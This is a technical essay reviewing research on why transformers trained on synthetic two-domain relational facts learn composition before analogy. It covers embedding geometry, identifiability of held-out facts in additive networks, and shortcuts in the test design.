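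The four-layer model's domains showed no clear alignment. Deeper models can do well on analogy with a suitable learning rate, so it would be useful to compare this model with a deep one that succeeds. If the successful model's input embeddings were still unaligned, then analogy would not require alignment in the input embeddings. The model might instead align the domains in a later layer, as Minegishi and colleagues report for pretrained language models, or use another method entirely.

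### Geometry where a lookup table would do

A transformer could store the atomic facts without any meaningful arrangement of the entities. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast two ways of memorising the links of a graph. In a lookup table, which they call associative memory, each node $u$ has an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, and a weight matrix $W$ records which nodes are linked. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves contain the information. In the simplest case, the scores for the next node $v$ are

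$$\Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v) \quad\text{(lookup)}, \qquad \Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v) \quad\text{(geometric)}.$$

Only the geometric version represents nodes as near or far when they never occurred together in training.

One experiment used a graph with many separate paths of equal length leading out from a central node. The model memorised every link and then had to name the first node on the path to a given endpoint. With a lookup table, this takes up to ten lookups in a row, and the model got no training on the intermediate steps. It still reached accuracies of up to 100% on endpoints held out from the path-finding training, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The model could find the answer in one step because the vector for each endpoint lay close to the vector for the first node on its path.

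The obvious explanations for this arrangement failed one after another:

- Path-finding practice isn't necessary, since the geometry also appeared in models that trained only on single links.
- The networks had room for a lookup table. On small graphs, the same networks fitted the data with their entity vectors frozen at random values.
- Lookup is not harder to find. On a small graph it took two training steps, while the geometry took about 100.
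- Geometry isn't much more compact. For sparse graphs, a lookup table needs at most twice as many bits, and its weights are at most twice as large.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry to a spectral bias in a network with only an embedding and an output layer. Training keeps patterns that vary slowly across the graph and filters out those that vary quickly. The researchers conjecture that transformers have the same bias, mixed with some lookup, but it is still an open question why the geometry prevails in deep models.

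The preference is not universal. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained eight-layer transformers to name a node's successor in 60-node graphs, then correlated distances between the vectors with distances in the graph.

| Graph | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 |
| Cycle | 0.04 |
| Random graph with three links per node | 0.33 |
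| Small-world graph | 0.63 |

Memorisation was essentially perfect in all four cases. Reddy and colleagues conclude that geometry appears only when the nodes are hard to interchange. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues often saw a zigzag pattern, with neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. They count this as geometric, but a correlation of distances would miss it. The cycle is also a poor test when its links run one way. The distance from one node to the next is 1 and the distance back is 59, so if the calculation included both directions, even a perfect ring of vectors would show no correlation. The chain doesn't have this problem, and Reddy and colleagues report the same overall pattern with two-way links. Their result is a good reason not to assume that a model has arranged two domains geometrically because it has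 memorised them.

Geometric memory would not find counterparts by itself anyway, because it reflects closeness in the graph, which does not identify the right counterpart. In the default world, the held-out entity links directly to the other nine entities in its domain, and each of those links to its own counterpart, so the nine wrong answers are two steps away while the right one is three steps away.

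The relation labels contain the missing information. Each entity occurs with 18 labels, nine on outgoing arrows and nine on incoming ones. Its counterpart occurs with the same 18, while any other entity, in either domain, normally shares only two of them. If training drew together entities that occur with the same labels, counterparts would be close to each other and the Dirichlet energy would fall. This is a conjecture, and one reason to doubt it is that the model only has to predict entities, never labels.

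### Parallelograms in word embeddings

Similar contexts do produce this kind of geometry in word embeddings, the older technique of giving each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. In such embeddings, king − man + woman often lands near queen, so the four words form a parallelogram. Many explanations start from pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

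$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, derived the parallelogram from embeddings that factorise this quantity, with explicit terms for the error. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, give an account that transfers well to domains and roles. They describe each word by a list of attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and assume that each attribute affects a word's contexts independently of the others. The PMI is then a sum with one term per attribute. For any context word $c$, the terms for royalty cancel:

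$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},c) - \mathrm{PMI}(\text{queen},c) = \mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},c) - \mathrm{PMI}(\text{woman},c).$$

Vectors that reproduce the pointwise mutual information (PMI) also satisfy this equality, so the four words of an analogy form a parallelogram. In a simulated vocabulary with eight attributes, analogies were perfect once the vectors had eight dimensions.

In Minegishi and colleagues' world, domain and role behave much like two such attributes. An entity's role determines which labels it occurs with, and its domain almost entirely determines which other entities it occurs with. Counterparts therefore differ in one attribute, their domain, and *f* is the direction of that change.

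The theory also suggests why holding out a correspondence need not matter much. In text, the analogies survive even if one deletes every direct co-occurrence of the paired words, such as king with queen and man with woman. Korchinski and colleagues explain that with $d$ attributes there are $2^d$ possible words, so each word loses only one of its $2^d$ co-occurrence values, too few to move its vector noticeably. The held-out correspondence is likewise one fact among many about the two entities.

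Noise does more damage as the number of dimensions increases, because the additional dimensions capture it. This might help explain why Minegishi and colleagues' widest model performed poorly, although an unsuitable learning rate is a simpler explanation.

The theory does not apply directly to transformers, because it predicts that analogy should be robust and in the experiments it is fragile. The theory describes vectors fitted to co-occurrence statistics, whereas a transformer learns to predict the last token of a sequence and can do so in many ways. It also describes only the finished vectors, not the order in which a network learns things. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives exact solutions for how linear representations develop during training, starting with linear networks. A similar analysis of two domains with shared labels could show whether the delay before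 analogy is inherent in the learning process.

### An experiment that would decide

Some work intervenes on the geometry instead of only measuring it. Dats (2026), in *On the Geometry of Analogical Reasoning in Latent Space*, built the offset into a network that computes the difference between the vectors of each example pair, averages the differences and applies the average to a new case. On ARC, a collection of visual puzzles, this generalised better than approaches that rely on attention to capture the relation. So a common offset can support analogy, but the result doesn't show that an ordinary transformer uses one. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, found that replacing internal vectors at critical positions in language models could partly repair failed analogies.

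The closest precedent for a decisive test is a study of plain factual recall. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, with every relation a random one-to-one mapping. They found that a subject's vector is a sum of components, one for each relation, and that the feedforward block selects the component for the queried relation. They confirmed this by altering one component, after which the model gave the altered answer for that relation and mostly kept its answers for the others. They then froze the network and wrote newly invented facts into the subjects' vectors. The network answered many of the new questions without further training.

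This is also an alternative to the offset account. If a transformer stored correspondence facts in the same way, Derya would be a component of Dora's vector, and the model would select it when given *f*. No training example would have added that component for a held-out correspondence. A model could therefore store all its facts geometrically and still fail at analogy.

An experiment could separate the two accounts using the network of Minegishi and colleagues, after it has learned the nine training correspondences but before it can produce the tenth. The experimenter would average the offset between the input embeddings of the nine known pairs, then move the held-out source's embedding so that it differs from its counterpart's input embedding by that average. All other weights would stay the same, including the counterpart's output vector. If the model now gave the right answer, and a random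 move of the same length didn't help, misalignment would have been the obstacle. If it still failed, the nine known answers would probably come from something closer to memorisation.

A second run could test whether alignment is necessary by freezing the input embeddings at random values from the start. Ravfogel and colleagues and Noroozizadeh and colleagues both used this control, and their networks could still memorise the facts. If a network with frozen embeddings memorised the nine correspondences and still found the tenth, the alignment that Minegishi and colleagues measured would be a by-product of learning the analogy rather than its cause.

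## How does the structure of the training relations shape each ability?

Minegishi and colleagues varied the training data of their two-domain world in eight ways. Changes to the relation labels and arrows mostly affected analogy more than composition, as would be expected if counterparts align through the relation labels they share.

| Change to the training data | Composition | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
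| More entities | Slower, in step with training accuracy | Much slower |
| 1,000 relation labels instead of 10,000 | Succeeds | Succeeds, then fades |
| 100 relation labels | Succeeds | Never appears |
| More composed facts held out | Later | Little effect |
| 90% of correspondence facts held out | Little effect | Never appears |
| Fewer arrows in each domain | Robust | Fails as the graph gets sparser |
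| More mislabelled arrows in the second domain | Not reported | Gets steadily worse |
| Four or five domains instead of two | Not reported | Succeeds, soonest with five |
| Matching lists of entities instead of the token *f* | Not reported | Succeeds, but levels off lower |

Holding out more of one fact type barely affects the other ability. In the default world, holding out 90% of a fact type would leave 144 composed facts to train on, but only one correspondence fact. A model can fit a single example such as (Ann, *f*, Aylin) by answering "Aylin" whenever *f* appears, so the failure to generalise from it may have little to do with relational structure.

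Rarity also complicates the effect of adding entities. Minegishi and colleagues explain the growing delay by the larger structure that the model has to capture. However, composed facts multiply much faster than correspondence facts. With $n$ entities per domain, and before any facts are held out, correspondence facts make up a share of

$$\frac{1}{2(n-1)^2 + 1}$$

of the data. That is 3% for five entities per domain, 0.6% for ten and 0.02% for fifty. In a larger world the model has more to align and also sees *f* less often.

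The experiment with several domains has the same problem. It used 100 entities, split into two domains of 50, four of 25 or five of 20, with a separate token for the step from the first domain to each of the others. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the quick success with five domains to the domains' smaller size. But the share of correspondence facts is also about ten times as high with five domains as with two. Repeating these facts until their share is the same in every world would separate the two explanations.

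### Why the number of labels matters

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that analogy needs many different labels because the model has to tell entities apart by their roles. Yet even 100 labels make the roles easy to distinguish. Each entity shares all nine labels on its outgoing arrows with its counterpart in the second domain, but on average fewer than one with any other entity there. The training data therefore still contain enough information to identify the right match, so the difficulty must be in learning it.

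A rough heuristic count, which does not come from Minegishi and colleagues, suggests one reason. Suppose a model stores every atomic fact exactly by addition, so that each label's vector equals the step from the source to the target. Ten entities have 10 × 9 = 90 arrows between them. If all 90 labels differ, each label's vector can match its own arrow, so the entities can lie anywhere. Moving all ten together changes none of the steps, which leaves nine positions, relative to the tenth, to choose freely.

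Each repeated label takes away some of that freedom. If the arrows from a to b and from c to d have the same label, the two steps must be equal, so $b - a = d - c$. With $L$ distinct labels there are $90 - L$ such equations, and the number of free positions is

$$9 - (90 - L) = L - 81.$$

A useful exact layout normally needs more than about 81 distinct labels. With fewer, the only exact solution is normally one that puts all ten entities at the same point. The second domain doesn't change this number, because it has the same labels and its layout only has to be a shifted copy of the first.

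Each of the ten entities draws nine different labels from a pool of $R$, so the expected number of distinct labels in use is $R\,[1 - (1 - 9/R)^{10}]$.

| Labels in the pool | Distinct labels in use | Free positions | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | None | Never appears |
| 1,000 | 86 | 5 | Appears, then fades |
| 10,000 | 90 | 9 | Appears |

The number of repeats understates the damage when two arrows with the same label end at the same entity, because an exact layout must then put their sources at the same point. With a pool of 1,000, about 30% of random worlds contain such a pair.

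The match with the results is suggestive, but a correct answer doesn't require an exact layout, since the right entity only has to outscore the others. The experiment with several domains shows that the count can't be a strict limit. With 50 entities per domain, an exact layout needs more than 49² = 2,401 distinct labels. The paper doesn't give the size of the pool for this experiment, but the default pool of 10,000 would provide only about 2,178, and analogy emerged anyway. The count also doesn't explain why analogy later fades with 1,000 labels.

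Repeated labels seem more likely to gradually worsen an aligned layout's fit to the training facts than to rule the layout out at some threshold. One could test this by fixing the number of distinct labels at, for example, 75, 80, 85 and 90, and checking whether analogy improves gradually or jumps near 81.

### When arrows are missing

Analogy failed as Minegishi and colleagues removed more arrows from the graph. Counting equations and label vectors wrongly predicts that this sparsity would make no difference. With 10,000 labels, removing an arrow nearly always removes one equation and one label vector together, so an exact layout is as easy to find as before.

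Composition remained strong, but this is weaker evidence of compositional ability than it seems, because a model could use a shortcut through the last label and the domain. That shortcut needs only the atomic fact with that label, however few other arrows there are.

Which arrows are missing matters a lot for analogy. The paper describes removing a fraction of the atomic facts from the training data but doesn't specify whether the same arrows are removed from both domains. If they are, the domains remain exact copies, but if arrows are removed independently, many lose their partner in the other domain, and the experiment tests imperfect correspondence as well as sparsity.

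Suppose 80% of the arrows are missing from each domain. An entity starts with 18 arrows, nine in each direction. If the same arrows are missing from both domains, the entity loses all 18 with probability $0.8^{18}$, or about 2%. If arrows are removed independently in each domain, each one survives in both with probability 0.04, so the entity has no shared arrow left with probability $0.96^{18}$, or about 48%. An entity with no shared arrow cannot be matched directly to its counterpart, so a wrong answer about it might reflect missing evidence rather than a failure to learn.

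### What a set of facts determines

Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, gives a precise test for whether the evidence is sufficient, at least in networks that store facts by addition. These are linear networks, not transformers. Each entity $a$ has one vector $x_a$ and each relation has one vector $r$. The error on the fact (a, r, b) is

$$\epsilon = x_a + r - x_b,$$

and training reduces the sum of the squared errors. A few entities also have anchors, fixed coordinates towards which training pulls them, so that the layout as a whole can't drift.

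Composition in this theory means that one relation has the same effect as two others in sequence. In the two families, going to someone's father and then to his wife leads to the same person as "has-mother". The corresponding law is

$$r_{\text{father}} + r_{\text{wife}} = r_{\text{mother}}.$$

This differs from the composed queries discussed so far, which name both relations. An additive network can answer "Cara, has-father, has-wife" by adding three vectors, but it has to learn from the facts that the vector for "has-mother" equals the sum of the vectors for the other two relations.

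Because the errors are linear, each fact can be written as a row of numbers, with +1 for the source, +1 for the relation and −1 for the target. The law can also be written as a row. Suppose training includes only the first three facts in this table.

| | Cara | Ben | Dora | Ann | father | wife | mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Cara, has-father, Ben) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (Ben, has-wife, Dora) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
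| (Ben, has-mother, Ann) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

All three relations occur, but no combination of the three facts produces the law. Only the fact about Ben's mother has an entry for "mother", and it also has an entry for Ann that no other fact can cancel. The network can therefore fit the data with any vector for "has-mother" by adjusting Ann's vector.

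The fact (Cara, has-mother, Dora) adds the row (1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1). Adding the first two rows and subtracting this one gives the row for the law, so every solution that fits the facts must now obey the law. If the network also fits the facts that Ceren's father is Burak and that Burak's wife is Derya, it must place Ceren's mother at Derya, although no training fact states who Ceren's mother is.

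Rydel calls a law identifiable if it holds in every solution that fits the training facts. Provided that at least one solution obeys the law, this is the case exactly when its row, $\ell$, is a combination of the training rows. If $P$ projects onto all such combinations, the remaining ambiguity is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \ell - P\ell \rVert}{\lVert \ell \rVert},$$

which is zero for an identifiable law.

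The result of the test depends on the type of model. A lookup table could fit the same facts and give any answer about Ceren's mother, so no held-out fact is identifiable for it. A transformer can store facts like a lookup table or by adding vectors. The theory can therefore show that the training facts would be enough to identify a held-out fact for a network that adds vectors, but it can't show that a transformer will learn to add them.

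### How quickly the facts take effect

A network may need a long time to learn even an identifiable law. Rydel derives that time from the matrix $H = A^{\top}A/|D|$, where $A$ contains the training rows and $|D|$ is their number. Its eigenvectors are combinations of entity and relation vectors, called modes. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ measures how strongly the facts constrain mode $k$. In the shallowest network, the error in an identifiable law after $t$ passes through the data is approximately

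$$\delta(t) = \sum_k a_k\,\zeta_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t/\tau}.$$

Here $\zeta_k(0)$ is the initial error in mode $k$, $a_k$ is how much the law depends on that mode, and $\tau$ is a constant set by the learning rate and the number of rows. A mode with twice the eigenvalue converges in half the time, and a mode with an eigenvalue of zero never changes. In deeper linear networks, which compute the vectors as a product of several matrices, the modes affect one another, and Rydel calculates numerically how they change during training.

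To test the theory, Rydel trained networks on 16 laws at once. The laws differed in how many entities they covered and how often their facts appeared. At depth 1, the slowest law took 5.4 times as long as the fastest, with median times from 4,000 to 21,438 passes. The ratio fell to 2.0 at depth 2 and 1.2 at depth 3. Given only the starting weights and the training facts, the theory predicted at least 98.8% of the times to within 25 passes at every depth. (The size of the differences is not typical of random data, because Rydel chose worlds that would spread the times out.)

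Two inferences of the same form can appear at very different times in one network because of the facts that support them. Composition and analogy differ in their supporting facts as well as their form, so the difference in form may not fully explain the delay between them.

The theory also suggests why missing arrows could harm analogy even when the remaining evidence is sufficient. In an additive network, the relevant modes are those in which the offset between an entity and its counterpart differs from one entity to another. The constraint on these modes comes from arrows that have the same label in both domains. If 80% of those arrows are missing, the constraint is about a fifth as strong per pass and alignment takes at least five times as many passes, so a run of 100 passes could easily end before the domains align.

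This explanation also fits larger worlds. Each entity has more arrows, but each pass through the training data contains many more facts, so on balance alignment takes more training steps. The explanation is extrapolated from linear networks trained by plain gradient descent, and nobody has tested it on transformers. A simple test would be to train a transformer on a sparse world for much longer.

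### One fact that completes many others

Rydel's second experiment shows how much the position of a fact can matter. Each world had two groups of facts, both with 16 two-step paths and four examples of the relation that should match them. In one group, the four examples joined the ends of observed paths, as (Cara, has-mother, Dora) does. In the other, they joined pairs of entities that appeared in no path, so the facts did not determine the law, even though the group had just as many examples of every relation.

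Rydel trained the network on these facts for a long time, then added one linking fact to the second group, joining the ends of one observed path. A control network continued training from the same weights without the linking fact. The table gives accuracy on held-out compositions 2,000 passes later, averaged over 200 worlds at each depth.

| Depth | With the linking fact | Without it |
|---|---|---|
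| 1 | 77.4% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 2.6% |

The score was lower at depth 1 because the networks needed more training there, and every network with the linking fact eventually reached 90%. The median time was 1,850 passes at depth 1, 160 at depth 2 and 60 at depth 3. Without the link, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The link reduced the ambiguity $\rho$ from only 0.26 to zero, so even a fairly small undetermined part was enough to block nearly all the inferences.

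In a third experiment, which comes closer to analogy, the network learned two 3 × 3 grids with different entities but the same relation vectors. Anchors fixed the position of the first grid, but nothing fixed the second grid relative to it. Rydel then added a single fact that led from an entity in the first grid to one in the second. In the test, the network received a starting entity in the first grid and the number of steps along each relation, and had to identify the entity they led to in the second grid.

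With the link, networks at depths 1, 2 and 3 correctly answered an average of 77.8, 79.9 and 80.0 of the 80 held-out questions after 30,000 passes, compared with fewer than one without it. All 80 answers depended on the same missing quantity, the shift between the grids, so one fact could determine them all. Adding the link also caused 468 of 600 networks to get at least one of the original facts they had already learned wrong, though all but one of these networks recovered.

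In an additive network, one correspondence fact is enough to determine the shift between two domains. With 90% of the correspondences held out, the transformer had one such fact but still failed. A standard transformer also fails at composition with unused facts, which is automatic in an additive network.

A transformer can fit the same facts in ways that an additive network cannot, and additional training examples seem to matter partly because they make the transformer less likely to learn those ways. For example, a transformer that always answers "Aylin" cannot fit nine correspondences with nine different answers.

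### Learning which things belong together

A small experiment with a pretrained transformer shows a similar dependence on the pattern of training relations. In *Which Relations Can Be Generalized Implicitly?*, Bostock invented a matching game with eight sets, each containing one item from each of six categories. One set might include a cat, the colour blue, a diamond and Japan. The training sentences stated, for example, that the animal cat is matched with the colour blue, but they never named the sets.

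Six categories give 30 ordered pair types, such as animal to colour or colour to country. Bostock trained Pythia 70M, a small language model, on some pair types and tested it on others. If the training data never matched an animal with a country, the model had to infer from the other matches that the cat goes with Japan.

| Pair types in training | Average number of categories to which two others both lead | Untrained pair types |
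|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | No generalisation |
| 12 | 0.6 | Some generalise |
| 24 | 2.5 | Proper generalisation |

The middle column, calculated by assuming that pair types are chosen at random, suggests why more pair types help. If training matches both the cat and the colour blue with the diamond, then "cat" and "blue" share a correct answer. Shared answers aligned entities in Xu and colleagues' experiments on attribute transfer. With six pair types, two categories rarely share an answer, while with 24 they usually share several.

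Bostock proposes that the model learns the sets as hidden concepts and can then go from "cat" to the set and from the set to "Japan", without passing through the colour or the diamond. Results from a toy transformer trained from scratch support this. With 24 pair types, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors) could identify which set an item belonged to. The evidence from Pythia is less clear, because the probe was already accurate before training. Bostock suspects that the early accuracy came from how the probe's examples were split.

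Bostock contrasts this success with the failure of language models to combine "Rob's father is John" and "John's father is Alex". Bostock attributes the difference to family chains being arbitrarily long, while a set lookup always takes the same small number of steps. But length can't be the whole explanation, because transformers learn two-step chains if training uses the same facts in other chains.

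A more useful difference is that in the game, two steps within a set always lead to the same item as one direct step, and training includes many of the direct steps. These direct steps act like Rydel's linking facts. Training on separate facts about who is whose father provides nothing comparable, because no fact directly joins Rob to Alex.

Bostock has partly withdrawn another section of the post, which tested whether networks could learn the operations of various algebraic groups. Networks seemed unable to learn infinite groups cut down to a finite size, but these groups also had much less training data per element. A small network did learn one of them under fairer conditions. The results of the sparse-graph experiment could be misread in the same way, because removing arrows also leaves each entity with fewer training facts.

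### Facts that break the pattern

Real domains rarely match perfectly. To imitate this, Minegishi and colleagues gave some arrows in the second domain a random new label. Analogy got steadily worse as the share of mislabelled arrows rose, even though a few wrong labels don't make the correct counterpart ambiguous. With half the arrows mislabelled, an entity still shares about nine of its 18 labels with its counterpart and hardly any with other entities. As with missing arrows, weaker evidence may simply take longer to have an effect.

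These errors are also unusually mild because, with a pool of 10,000 labels, the new label is almost always one that no other arrow uses. The model can fit the mislabelled fact by giving that label its own vector, without moving any entity. The arrow no longer helps to align the domains, but it doesn't misalign them either.

*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) shows that, for rankings, facts that contradict a rule can do more harm. For example, if nine teams are ranked from 1 to 9 and a model learns that each team beats the next one down, it should infer that team 3 beats team 7. If the training data also includes an exception, such as team 6 beating team 4, the model has to memorise it and still rank the other teams correctly.

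The theory covers kernel models, which learn only a weighted sum of fixed features. For a pair that was not in training, the model's score depends only on the ranks $r_j$ and $r_k$ that it has inferred for the two teams. For a training pair with the correct label $y$, which is 1 if the first team wins and −1 if it loses, memory contributes as well:

$$f_{jk} = \begin{cases} r_j - r_k & \text{for an unseen pair,}\\ m\,y + (1-m)(r_j - r_k) & \text{for a training pair.}\end{cases}$$

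The weight of memory, $m$, lies between 0 and 1. It grows with $\alpha$, which measures how much the features represent each pair of teams as a unit instead of separately. The model can't memorise the exception when $\alpha = 0$, and it memorises everything and can't generalise when $\alpha = 1$.

Between these extremes, the exception also distorts the ranking. The inferred ranks of teams 4 to 6 are typically reversed, which pushes team 3 down and team 7 up. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the model predicts that team 7 beats team 3, even though the exception involves neither team. Without an exception, the model never makes this kind of error when $\alpha$ is below 1.

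A stronger penalty on large weights can cause the same error, even though such penalties usually favour general rules. Here the penalty restricts separate storage of the exception, so the model fits more of it by adjusting the ranks. Cheng and Lippl found the predicted pattern in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 language models when they trained only the final readout on new rankings. As the penalty increased, accuracy on teams 3 and 7 eventually fell below chance, while accuracy on teams 1 and 3 declined but never fell below chance.

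The theory doesn't cover transformers trained from scratch, whose features change during training. An experiment could test whether it carries over to them by mislabelling arrows in the two domains with labels that already occur elsewhere, so that the model can't fit each error with an unused vector. If the theory carries over, a few such errors should disturb the alignment of entities whose own arrows are all correct, and stronger weight decay should make the disturbance worse.

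## How much of the gap comes from the tests themselves?

The training data affect what the model can learn, but the two tests also differ in ways that have little to do with composition or analogy. Test design can reverse the result. Xu and colleagues found that analogy succeeded and composition failed when training included no composed facts. In Minegishi and colleagues' side-by-side experiment, several features of the tests favour composition. The paper doesn't discuss these features, but they follow from its definitions.

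### One question against 144

Each default run holds out one correspondence fact but 144 composed facts, or 162 if a chain may return to its starting entity.

The imbalance remains in the smaller world that Minegishi and colleagues use to illustrate the order of learning. Each domain there has five entities, so holding out 10% of the five correspondences would mean holding out 0.5. The paper doesn't specify how this is rounded, but a run must hold out at least one correspondence to test analogy. The same world has about 12 held-out composed facts.

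A one-question test gives a noisy result, but it doesn't make the question harder, so it can't explain why analogy comes late on average. It does let a reasoner find the answer by elimination, without using any relations, because nine of the ten entities in the second domain are already known counterparts. Gradient descent does little to favour this strategy, because the right answer to every training question is an entity that training has rewarded after *f*. Holding out two correspondences at once would rule out elimination.

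### The last relation nearly gives the answer away

Labels rarely repeat in the default world, so the last label and the domain are nearly always enough to answer a composed query. For example, if the query is (a1, r17, r5) and r5 labels only the arrows from a2 to a3 and from b2 to b3, the answer must be a3, whatever r17 means.

How well this shortcut works depends on how often labels repeat. Each of the other nine entities in the domain uses nine different labels from a pool of $R$, so the probability that a given arrow shares its label with another arrow in its domain is

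$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{9}{R}\right)^9.$$

| Labels in the pool | Arrows that share their label | Accuracy of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 8% | About 96% |
| 100 | 57% | About 70% |

The last column is for a model that uses the domain and the last label to pick the entity that label most often leads to. These figures are estimates calculated from probabilities, not simulation results.

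The default network could learn the shortcut from atomic facts alone. Its position embeddings affect only how attention compares tokens, so r5 enters the residual stream as the same vector whether it is the second token of an atomic query or the third token of a composed one. If training on atomic facts associates r5 with a3 and b3, that association is also present when a composed query ends in r5. Attention to a1 can supply the domain. If the network still answered composed queries after all composed facts were removed from training, it would have learned the shortcut.

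The results with 100 labels are harder to explain by the last label alone. Minegishi and colleagues describe composition as closely following training accuracy in every setting, and they report that the model reliably memorises its training facts. If held-out accuracy comes close to 100% there, the model must be using the first half of the query as well as the last label. For example, if r17 can lead to a2 or a6 and r5 can leave from a2 or a9, only a2 fits both. A network that matches the two labels in this way is using the bridge entity, even if it never writes a2 into the residual stream as a separate step.

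About 90% of held-out composed facts have a counterpart in the training data with the same two labels in the other domain. A model could also answer these facts by memorising that r17 followed by r5 leads to b3, for example, and then switching domains. This seems unlikely, because switching domains is close to what the analogy test requires, and analogy never appears with 100 labels.

Success with 100 labels is therefore the study's best evidence that composition is more than a shortcut. The evidence could be much stronger if the score were reported separately for facts that end in a label the domain uses more than once. With 100 labels, about 82 of the 144 held-out composed facts are of this kind, and a model relying on the shortcut would get only about half of them right. The default world has about one such fact per run, so the main composition result provides almost no evidence about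 them.

Longer chains are a common way to expose shortcuts. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, trained the transformer BERT to work out a chain of four linked values. It reached 100% accuracy on the fourth value but performed at about chance on the fifth and sixth. ALBERT, a version of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer, could continue the chain. In the default relational world, though, longer chains would not expose the shortcut, because the last label of a three-step chain reveals the answer just as well.

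### Different sequences that do the same thing

Such regularities can account for nearly all of a composition score. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters, then tested them on new sequences of the same functions. They call two sequences composition equivalent if both produce the same output from the same input. For example, sorting a string and then picking its most frequent letter gives the same result as picking the letter first and then sorting, because sorting a single letter doesn't change it.

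The researchers compared two sets of six functions. One set contained random letter substitutions, chosen so that no two sequences of them had the same effect. The other contained string operations such as sorting, extracting vowels and shifting each letter forward, which produce many equivalent sequences. The main models had three layers and were trained on 100,000 examples. They learned to apply the training sequences to new strings with 90% to 100% accuracy.

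On new sequences of substitutions, models trained only on final outputs scored zero at every length from two to six. Adding an identity function, which leaves the string unchanged, made their performance nearly perfect. The identity function can go anywhere in a sequence without changing the result, so many test sequences now had an exact equivalent in training. A 12-layer model showed similar trends.

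The string operations let Pruthi and colleagues vary the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. The table gives the results for sequences of six functions.

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Even weak equivalence between sequences affects accuracy. These results count two sequences as equivalent if their outputs match on at least 1% of inputs. With a threshold of 95% instead, accuracy was about 84% on the split meant to have no shared equivalences, because that split still contained many partial equivalences.

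Models that were also trained on the intermediate outputs did much better on new sequences. But when the data contained equivalences, these models sometimes gave the right final output after wrong intermediate ones, so a correct answer was weak evidence that the model had followed the steps.

The same effect appeared in a pretrained model. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs, using nine tasks with six solutions each. Adding four solutions to a task's training data substantially improved accuracy on that task, but accuracy on tasks left out of training barely improved. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the function names with random strings, so the model wasn't simply recognising names. They argue that a composition should count as unseen only if no training sequence has the same overall effect.

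Their functions transform strings, so applying this standard to relational facts is a further inference. Strictly, equivalent sequences must give the same outputs for the same inputs, but a pair of labels in the default world usually applies to only one entity per domain. In a looser sense, all eight chains that end with the arrow from a2 to a3 are equivalent because they all return a3. When one of them is in the test, about six of the other seven are in training, and the chance that all seven are missing from training is about one in ten million. Nearly every held-out composed fact therefore has an equivalent in the training data in this looser sense.

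### How far each test lies from the training data

Pruthi and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on module coverage, meaning how similarly the functions are distributed in training and testing. If $P(T_j)$ is the distribution of functions at position $j$ in a sequence of length $k$, their measure of the shift is

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big).$$

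The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the training and test distributions match and infinite when the test uses something that never occurs in training. A second measure compares the distributions of neighbouring pairs of functions in the same way. Accuracy fell steadily as the position shift grew, even in models trained on intermediate outputs, and it fell faster when the data contained equivalences.

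The composition test in the side-by-side experiment involves almost no position shift, because training chains use nearly every arrow as both a first and a second step. The analogy test shows a larger shift if the measure includes pairs of a token and the answer that follows it. The held-out counterpart never follows *f* in training, so the divergence is infinite. In the composition test, the last label of a held-out composed fact has preceded the right answer about six times in other chains and once in an atomic fact.

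The coverage principle, under which a model can swap fragments that give the same answers in at least $k$ shared contexts, suggests a similar imbalance. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that with 5,000 training examples, such swaps could reach every test query built from known steps at $k = 1$, but that a single shared context was not enough evidence in practice.

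The internal vectors also reflected the strength of the evidence. Chang and colleagues measured how much more similar the vectors were when two queries shared an intermediate result than when they didn't. The difference was 0.28 for $k$ below 3, 0.43 for $k = 3$ and 0.50 for $k$ above 3. It was zero for queries outside the coverage.

Counting contexts in the default relational world shows strong support for composition. For example, one held-out chain runs from a1 through a2 to a3. Another entity, a4, also has an arrow to a2, and the openings "a1, r17" and "a4, r8" are interchangeable if both lead to a2. The two openings share six possible continuations, excluding the test question and chains that return to their start. On average, training includes about five of these for both openings. Several entities could take a4's place, so the best available $k$ is typically five or six.

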